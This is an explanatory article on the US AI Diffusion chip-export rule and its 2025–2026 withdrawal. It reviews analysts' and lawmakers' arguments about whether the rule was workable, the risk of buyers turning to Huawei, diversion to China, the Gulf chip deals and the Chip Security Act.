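# How security analysts and lawmakers reacted to the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule

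## What did the AI Diffusion rule require, and what was withdrawn in May 2025?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion rule, was a US export regulation that governed where companies could send advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models, and in what quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026.

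### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is based on the reasoning that chips are the part of advanced AI that is hardest for a rival to replace. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialized chips running for months, while the designs of such models are often public or easy to work out. This reasoning goes back to the first chip controls, of October 2022, which required a license to ship advanced chips to China. BIS had concluded that China's military and intelligence services would use AI to plan faster, design weapons and monitor the population.

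In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for these chips to more countries and to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated.

That left most other buyers free, so a Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese parent could order as many chips as it could pay for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned by press reports, which it found credible, that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It was also concerned that the largest computing clusters, which could train frontier models, might end up in places where theft or diversion (the onward movement of lawfully exported chips to someone who may not have them) was likely. While the earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from a few countries, the AI Diffusion rule dealt with large numbers going anywhere else. Alan Estevez,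 who then ran BIS, described the aim in its January 2025 announcement as "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world."

### What the rule required

The AI Diffusion rule started with a worldwide license requirement for exports of any chip above a threshold of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800 TPP, with a lower one for chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

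Almost nobody would have faced that requirement in full, because the rest of the rule provided ways around it. A buyer's options depended mostly on the country, and the rule sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a license once they signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Eligibility also depended on where the parent company was based, so the German subsidiary of an Emirati firm did not qualify.

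The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The rule changed nothing for them, and BIS would continue to refuse most applications.

The middle tier covered all remaining countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. BIS would normally approve licenses for a middle-tier country until the chips licensed to it reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. It would refuse licenses beyond that cap. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

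Press accounts give conflicting figures for what this meant in chips, so the sum is worth doing from the rule's own text. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) put another of the rule's limits, the one for approved companies, at 320,000 advanced chips. In the rule that limit is 5,064,000,000 TPP, which gives the value of one chip:

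5,064,000,000 ÷ 320,000 = 15,825 TPP

This matches the H100. The country cap then works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

BIS very probably used the same measure, since every quarterly limit it set for approved companies is a round number when divided by 15,825. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same cap would have allowed fewer of them.

The rule had a separate exception for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license if neither it nor its parent company was in an embargoed country. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to ship to it directly, not through a distributor. These orders would not have counted toward the country caps, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

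Under the rule, the largest volumes of chips were meant to go through data center operators that BIS had vetted and given one of two kinds of approval. These operators could have imported chips without a license for each shipment if they met requirements on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains.

Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a single approval valid almost everywhere, with limits set as percentages of all the AI computing power they owned. They could place no more than 25 percent of it outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 in the middle tier and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, such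 as Malaysia.

Companies from the middle tier could apply country by country. Each company had an absolute limit in each country, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP (total processing performance) at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep the companies' computing clusters in each country about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

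| Limit | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap, if doubled | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| Approved middle-tier company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved middle-tier company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Chips that went to approved operators did not count toward the country cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so no country had a fixed ceiling on the chips inside its borders. The phrase "hard national compute caps" in Gayed's (2026) investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, is therefore misleading. Poland, for example, could have hosted several approved operators, each with its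 own allowance, in addition to the roughly 49,900 H100s available to everyone else. The cap did seriously limit local companies and governments that could not or would not get approval.

Finally, the rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work.

### The announcement of May 2025

Reports that the administration planned to drop the rule appeared on 7 May 2025. The official announcement exists in two slightly different versions. A PDF dated 12 May says the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated 13 May and says "announced". In both, BIS promised a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at some later point,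 a replacement rule.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, ordered its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, effective immediately, but the Commerce Department had not yet rescinded it. Much of the press reported that the rule had already been rescinded, including AP in *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* and Nextgov in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Lawyers were more careful. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) accurately described an intention to rescind.

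BIS said it was withdrawing the rule because its requirements "would have stifled American innovation," burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." Kessler called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS did not explain in the announcement how it would distinguish trusted countries from adversaries without the tiers.

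BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- A policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It reminded exporters that existing catch-all controls can require a license for an otherwise free export when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, and BIS warned of the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models.
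- Advice to industry on spotting and preventing diversion.
- Guidance on China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. It concerned General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods that one knows to be involved in an export violation.

All three relied on powers BIS already had, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) advised clients that they now had to do more checks on their customers. The caps were gone, and sellers had taken over some of the licensing office's job of keeping chips away from China.

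### Eighteen months on the books

The AI Diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because an agency cannot delete a regulation by press release. BIS was slow to issue the regulation it had promised. It sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. The official description of that rule included rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion rule. BIS withdrew the final rule from review about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

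Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which then has a period in which it can strike them down by a special procedure. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, found that Congress had nothing to review yet in the planned rescission, because it was only a plan. But it found that Commerce should have submitted the blanket order not to enforce the rule, because that order suspended duties that were still law. Commerce had argued that it was only exercising its enforcement discretion. However, it had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which GAO cited as evidence that the order changed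 the position of people outside the agency.

The rule also caused a practical problem by staying on the books unenforced. It had rewritten the paragraph of the export regulations on advanced chips, and if BIS was ignoring the new text, exporters could reasonably wonder how much of the old text still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS answered part of that question by confirming that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China remained in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The law firm saw the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. For just over a year, there had been some doubt about a control aimed at China that neither administration had meant to loosen.

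The formal end came inside a regulation on another subject. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, does not mention the AI Diffusion rule at all. It announces the 2026 interim final rule, which added controls on remote access to chips and on exports to five countries. The same regulation, in force from 19 November, removed most of the AI Diffusion rule. By Gayed's item-by-item list, these parts went:

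- the worldwide license requirement
- the country tiers and caps
- the license exceptions for allies and for small orders
- the framework for approved data centers
- the control on model weights

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the rule that survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips for development, manufacture or storage without a license. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which places advanced chips made abroad with American technology under US export law. Before 2025, it covered these chips only when they were bound for certain countries. The Trump administration therefore kept the Biden rule's claim of worldwide jurisdiction over these chips but dropped the requirement of a license for every destination.

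### What counts as a reaction to the withdrawal

Much of what people quote as reaction to the withdrawal is about something else. Many analysts published their views between January and May 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect. An analyst who thought the rule's caps were too tight in February did not necessarily support scrapping them in May with no replacement ready. Other comments are about the chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the administration announced in the same week as the withdrawal. Someone could dislike both those deals and the caps.

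Staff at four research organizations, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND and the Institute for Progress, publish under their own names. They speak for themselves and can disagree with their colleagues, so it would be wrong to report an article by one CSIS fellow as "CSIS opposed the withdrawal."

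## Was the rule unworkable, and would it have pushed countries toward Chinese suppliers?

Supporters of the withdrawal made two claims, usually together. They said that BIS and the companies could not have administered the AI Diffusion rule, and that countries under a cap would have bought Chinese chips or built their own. Each claim needs its own evidence, because BIS might have had more paperwork than it could process even if Huawei had gained no customers.

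### The case in Congress

In April 2025, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and six other Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule before the 15 May deadline. Roger Wicker, one of the six, published their letter in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The senators wrote that companies would struggle to comply with the rule and the government would find it "even harder" to enforce. They expected buyers in capped countries to turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes." They also thought technology companies there might build their own AI industry, beyond the reach of US export controls.

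The senators gave no figures for any of this. They also overstated the rule's restrictions when they wrote that only the 18 top-tier allies would have access to American technology, since middle-tier buyers could have placed small orders without a license.

They had asked for a replacement as well as a withdrawal. When news of the planned rescission broke on 7 May, Ricketts welcomed it and said he looked forward to working on a new rule (*Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). There was still no new rule on 17 July, when Representative Mark Alford of Missouri and seven House colleagues wrote to Lutnick urging him to produce one quickly (Office of Representative Alford, 2025). They proposed security controls and know-your-customer checks, in which a seller verifies who a buyer is, for technology designed to train frontier models, while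 letting other American technology flow freely. They did not want a return to tiers and caps.

Under Alford's proposal, BIS would have had difficulty separating training from use, because the same chips can train models and run them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, had pointed this out in January on ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. Models perform better when they reason for longer before answering, which takes more computing power, so Heim saw the distinction between training and use blurring.

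### Could BIS and the companies have run it?

Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the rule "an immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" when he welcomed reports of its end. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (February 2025), Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow there, had counted 19 certification and policy requirements for a data center operator seeking the near-worldwide approval, from guarding chips in transit to vetting staff and disposing of old hardware.

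The process had more steps for a company from the middle tier. BIS strongly encouraged the company to have its government give the United States security assurances first. The company then needed the agreement of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and it had to show that it was cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers.

Harithas thought that delay alone could make some of these companies fail, because developers build data centers with borrowed money and count on customers arriving quickly. A Malaysian operator waiting for approval would have owed loan payments on an empty data center, so it would probably have leased the building to an American cloud company that already had approval. He thought Washington wanted this result because it would tie foreign computing to American firms.

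The burden was much lighter for the largest companies. In Frazier, Heim and colleagues' *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Heim said that the big cloud providers already met most of the security requirements. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said he was confident the company could comply fully. Heim accepted that smaller providers and new entrants would find it harder to comply.

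Some people who broadly supported the rule doubted BIS's capacity to enforce it. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, said on the same podcast that she would be watching "enforcement, enforcement, enforcement." BIS was reportedly short of money and struggling with its existing work, and the rule had greatly added to that work. A 29 April paper by CNAS staff (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but urged the government to match any revision to its enforcement capacity.

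Heim argued that the rule might have reduced the number of licenses. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper published on 14 January 2025, he described a policy with three aims that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, managing security risks, and letting useful technology spread. The policy used computing power to pursue all three. On ChinaTalk he explained that before the rule, Microsoft needed a license for every shipment of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. With a single approval for each big cloud company and no licenses for small orders, he said, BIS could have concentrated on large orders.

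That argument works for the Gulf states and Central Asia, where exporters had needed licenses since 2023, but not for Malaysia, India or Poland, where most buyers had needed none. Whether the total would have risen or fallen depends on how many chips American cloud companies were placing abroad and how many chips local firms were buying for themselves. Heim said someone needed to collect that data.

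The fullest case for repairing the rule came from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 8 May, days before the official announcement. It recommended keeping country tiers with several changes:

- Move Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the rest of the European Union into the favored group, and tell other governments that they could earn a place there.
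- Give India a higher cap.
- Drop the 7 percent limit for any one middle-tier country.
- Cut the license-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, then double it each year for three years.

The last change would have tightened the rule. A buyer could have set up several shell companies and collected an allowance for each. The senators named no enforcement problem this specific.

Carnegie warned mainly about the likely alternative, a separate deal with each country. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker one agreement, between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Four departments can object to a license or add conditions, and they can escalate disputes, in theory as far as the president. Carnegie called running thousands of requests through that process with no overall policy "a recipe for exporting nothing at all."

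Some of the rule's critics came to share this worry. After the withdrawal, Mittelsteadt told Reason in *What To Expect Now That Trump Has Scrapped Biden's Crippling AI Regulations* that country-by-country negotiation could produce "195 country-specific flavors of AI export controls" and overload the Commerce Department's licensing staff. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, a June 2025 article for the think tank ORF America, Bean agreed that the rule was too rigid and hard to enforce, but he thought negotiating and enforcing several bilateral deals would demand a great deal of the department.

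The critics were right that the rule was complicated, that it burdened smaller foreign operators most, and that BIS had too few people for it. But the evidence doesn't show that the rule was unworkable, because nobody ever tried to run it. BIS was slow to formalize the rescission, which gives the critics some support, but an agency that slow would also have trouble with dozens of custom agreements.

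### Would capped countries have turned to China?

Oracle (2025), which sells cloud computing, argued that customers who could not get American technology would turn to Chinese cloud providers running models such as DeepSeek's. Oracle had a financial interest in the rule because, by Harithas's account, it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit. Muzikarova (2025) made a similar prediction about the middle-tier countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

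Harithas was more careful about timing in his CSIS paper. He wrote that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and he expected capped countries to use up their allowances of American chips first. Later, he thought, governments that had learned they were deliberately being kept a generation behind would resent it and begin to hedge against Washington, as Western governments hedge against Beijing.

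He thought some might pursue a "Third Way": simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps based on RISC-V, an open chip design that anyone can use. Others might build on freely available Chinese models. (His political forecast was less good. He thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep the rule and expand it.)

Egan doubted that countries would build their own supply chains for advanced chips. The existing chain is narrow and very expensive to copy, and governments often talk about independence without paying for it. She pointed to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained about reliance on China for eight or nine years without reducing it much. But she accepted that the rule damaged trust in American technology more generally.

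That leaves the claim about Chinese chips, which depends on how many China could spare, how good they were, and whether anyone bought them.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 are far apart. Harithas cited a projection by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of that year. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Counted against the cap of about 49,900 H100s per middle-tier country, that comes to:

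1,800,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 36 country caps

200,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 4 country caps

If the officials' figure is right, Huawei could not have offered the roughly 120 middle-tier countries a serious alternative even if it had exported every chip it made. The SemiAnalysis figure would have been enough to supply some of them, but buyers in China wanted the chips too. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Chinese manufacturers were struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent.

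Huawei still could not meet demand in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and blamed tight supplies of components. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. There is no public figure for Huawei's sales of AI chips abroad in either year, so any claim about its share of foreign markets is a guess.

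Quality was the other obstacle. Harithas put the Ascend 910B's speed at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, which makes the Nvidia chip roughly six to eight times faster. The research group Epoch AI could identify the hardware used for 263 AI models, two of which had used Ascend chips. Huawei was also at a disadvantage in software, because most developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand, say, had the engineers to rebuild its systems for Huawei's equivalent.

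Huawei's position has improved since then, though mostly at home. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Huawei and other Chinese makers were overtaking Nvidia in the Chinese market. That is weak evidence about what foreign buyers would choose, since Nvidia could not sell its most advanced chips directly in China. The Straits Times describes Huawei's chips as still behind Nvidia's best. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek trained their models largely on Nvidia hardware, then used more domestic chips to run them. A Morgan Stanley analyst nevertheless saw the effective gap narrowing, partly because Huawei links very large numbers of weaker chips.

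For actual switching, the starting point is close to zero. Goodrich said in January 2025 that nobody had found a large data center outside China, meaning one equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, that ran entirely on Chinese chips. In the following two years Huawei found foreign governments willing to talk:

- **Malaysia.** In September 2026 the government was considering Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* described this as the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips over American ones. That wording runs ahead of events: Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported that Malaysia had announced no decision on a supplier.
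- **Egypt.** Huawei was competing to build a government AI data center, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's Malaysia story.
- **Latin America.** Huawei was only considering whether to deploy Ascend chips there in June 2026, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026), for *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

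Huawei also began selling computing time on its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported. Foreign customers can now use Chinese chips without importing them, so counts of exported chips will understate Huawei's reach.

### What the missing caps leave unknown

The caps never took effect, so nobody observed how buyers would have behaved under them. Few countries switched to Chinese suppliers, but supporters of the withdrawal can argue that more would have switched if the caps had taken effect, and the available evidence doesn't rule that out.

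Malaysia is the most useful case, because Harithas had expected the rule to hurt it more than any other country. Yet its government was considering Huawei sixteen months after the administration dropped the caps, and despite American warnings against these very chips. Nor is it clear that a cap would have stood in the project's way. Harithas put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at that price, it could buy:

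$494,000,000 ÷ $25,000 ≈ 19,800 chips

That is well under half the country cap, although private Malaysian buyers might have used up the cap first. A wish for control over national data seems to explain Malaysia's interest better than a shortage of American chips does. Resentment of a rule that ranked Malaysia below Belgium might have strengthened that wish, which was Harithas's point. But Malaysia wanted this control even without the rule, and it still said in November 2026 that its data centers must comply with US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

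The prediction that buyers would turn to China was weakest for 2025, when Huawei had almost no chips to spare. It would have become more plausible each year, as the fixed caps allowed fewer of the newest chips. Harithas calculated that the allowance of 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 13,200 of the newer GB300, and perhaps 6,400 of whatever chip would be standard in 2027. Huawei plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960, also in 2027.

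Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that the Biden administration wanted to lock in foreign buyers before China could make enough chips to compete, so the rule's designers probably knew that time was limited. Heim certainly knew, since he said in January 2025 that someone should recheck the evidence every year, and that the most likely way for the rule to fail was for officials to assume that China's weakness would last.

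## Did the withdrawal make it easier for China to use American chips?

Huawei could not meet demand even inside China, so Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips. Analysts who worried about the withdrawal saw two ways Chinese developers could use them through third countries. One was diversion, which was illegal both before and after the withdrawal. The other was remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time over a network on chips located in a country such as Malaysia. Export law largely did not restrict remote access until November 2026.

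### What the rule would have done about each route

The AI Diffusion rule guarded against diversion much better. A Malaysian company would have needed a license or BIS's approval to buy more than the small-order allowance, so BIS would have seen who was buying before the chips shipped. Shell companies could still have abused the allowance, as Carnegie had warned, but only through small orders.

The rule restricted remote access mostly through conditions on the chips' owners, such as the allied companies' promise not to rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. It did not require a license for renting itself, so a Chinese company could still have rented smaller amounts of computing power. The caps would have helped indirectly, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out.

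Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, thought dropping the rule would let China use "preexisting gaps" in the controls. In FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), published three days after the announcement, he argued that the rule would probably have made significant progress in keeping leading AI technology from China, but was too rigid for allies that wanted their own AI industries. He wanted a replacement that let countries buy freely once they screened foreign investment, aligned their export controls with Washington's and protected their research.

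In that argument, the gaps are preexisting. If so, the withdrawal left them open but did not create them. That is still a drawback, but a different one from the loosening that many critics described.

### The Gulf chip deals

Much of the alarm in May 2025 was about the administration's deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* gives the main numbers. Humain, a startup backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was building a 500-megawatt data center, and Nvidia was to ship 18,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia for it. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion together. A one-gigawatt data center was planned for Abu Dhabi as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The administration was reportedly considering letting the UAE have more than a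 million advanced chips.

These exports still needed licenses after the withdrawal because the 2023 requirement for the Gulf remained in force. BIS said in the week of the deals that they needed its approval. The withdrawal did remove the rule's limits on quantity for the Gulf states.

Those limits would have mattered most for the UAE. Georgia Adamson, a research associate at CSIS, said that American cloud companies would operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going there. Out of a million chips, that is 800,000. To stay within the rule's 7 percent limit for a single middle-tier country, the companies would have needed, between them and worldwide:

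800,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 11.4 million comparable chips

Whether they would have had that many depends on how fast they built elsewhere. The other 200,000 chips, if they were H100s, would have been about four times the country cap of 49,900. An Emirati company with BIS's approval could have received them in 2027, when its limit would have reached 320,000 H100s, but 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s would have exceeded even that limit. The rule would probably have made the UAE deal smaller or slower. The Saudi order was closer to what the rule allowed. By Harithas's conversions, 18,000 B200s count as about 41,000 H100s, which is under the country cap, and 18,000 GB300s count as about 68,000, which is over it.

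A group of Senate Democrats wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the agreements "amount to a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions." They asked for guardrails to keep technology from leaking to China and Russia. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that "deals like this require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails." Jimmy Goodrich, the RAND adviser, told Axios that the Gulf states would always hedge between Washington and Beijing.

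Later in May, Adamson told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought diversion was easy to deal with through security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach.

Egan largely agreed with Sacks about diversion, saying that inspections, safeguards and perhaps location tracking could manage it "pretty well." She was more concerned about the cloud, because a Chinese developer can use a shell company to rent computing power and train a model in a data center it does not own. She pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made large numbers of AI chips for Huawei because a shell company placed the order and TSMC did not investigate thoroughly enough. Even in the United States, cloud companies had no duty comparable to the requirement that banks know their customers well enough to spot money laundering. Egan thought checks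 would be even harder to ensure once another country was responsible for them. She supported exports in principle and considered adequate guardrails "very difficult but not impossible."

Adamson had visited a data center in the UAE and called its controls robust "in many ways." Many of these sites bar Chinese nationals. That protects the hardware but does little about customers who log in from elsewhere. One visit is also weak evidence about sites that had not yet been built. Adamson worried that the United States would not get the chips back soon once it had exported them, so she thought the controls had to be right beforehand and the Commerce Department needed the capacity to check them. With the AI Diffusion rule gone, she found the details of those controls "a bit hazy."

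### Checking where a chip is

Members of the House Select Committee introduced the Chip Security Act in the same week as the Gulf deals. The bill would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips, and chipmakers would have to report diversion.

One method relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than:

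300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers

With location verification, a fast reply can show that a chip is near Singapore and not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays, and no reply at all is only a reason to send an inspector. The test also can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Kuala Lumpur, they would pass every time. Location verification could therefore replace some of what the AI Diffusion rule would have done about diversion, but it would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which worried Egan more.

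In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

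The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 does not require timing signals. The Commerce Department could choose another mechanism, such as audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that these audits need only be "periodic." A data center that knows when inspectors are coming can move anything it wants to hide. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is simple, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and would require it to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable."

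The cost to the government is unlikely to be an obstacle to the Chip Security Act. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, roughly the price of 480 H100s. The administration did not obstruct the bill either. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Representative Bill Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help.

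*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the bill was on track to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill. Negotiators were still working on it in mid-November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The withdrawal did create one weakness of its own by making it unclear whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. An exporter selling to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could argue that the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement had replaced the 2023 one and was itself not being enforced.

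The May 2026 guidance rejected that reading, but the argument had some basis. Morrison Foerster says that the 2026 interim final rule "restores" earlier license requirements for the embargoed countries and two other country groups, which suggests that those requirements had lapsed.

After the withdrawal, exporters had an excuse for not applying for a license, which they would not have had under the 2023 controls or an enforced AI Diffusion rule. Cautious exporters would have applied anyway, but BIS could have removed the excuse by adding one paragraph to the guidance it issued alongside the withdrawal.

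### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but nobody has proved this. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

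The dates matter more here than the details. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) set out this sequence:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person.
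- Afterwards: the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

The activity that prompted the investigation therefore came before the AI Diffusion rule existed. Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, so the rule could have blocked only a few weeks of direct sales. It might have done more to limit purchases through intermediaries. If BIS had issued the same rule in 2023, it would have required a license for any large Megaspeed order, so the case is a fair argument for that kind of control.

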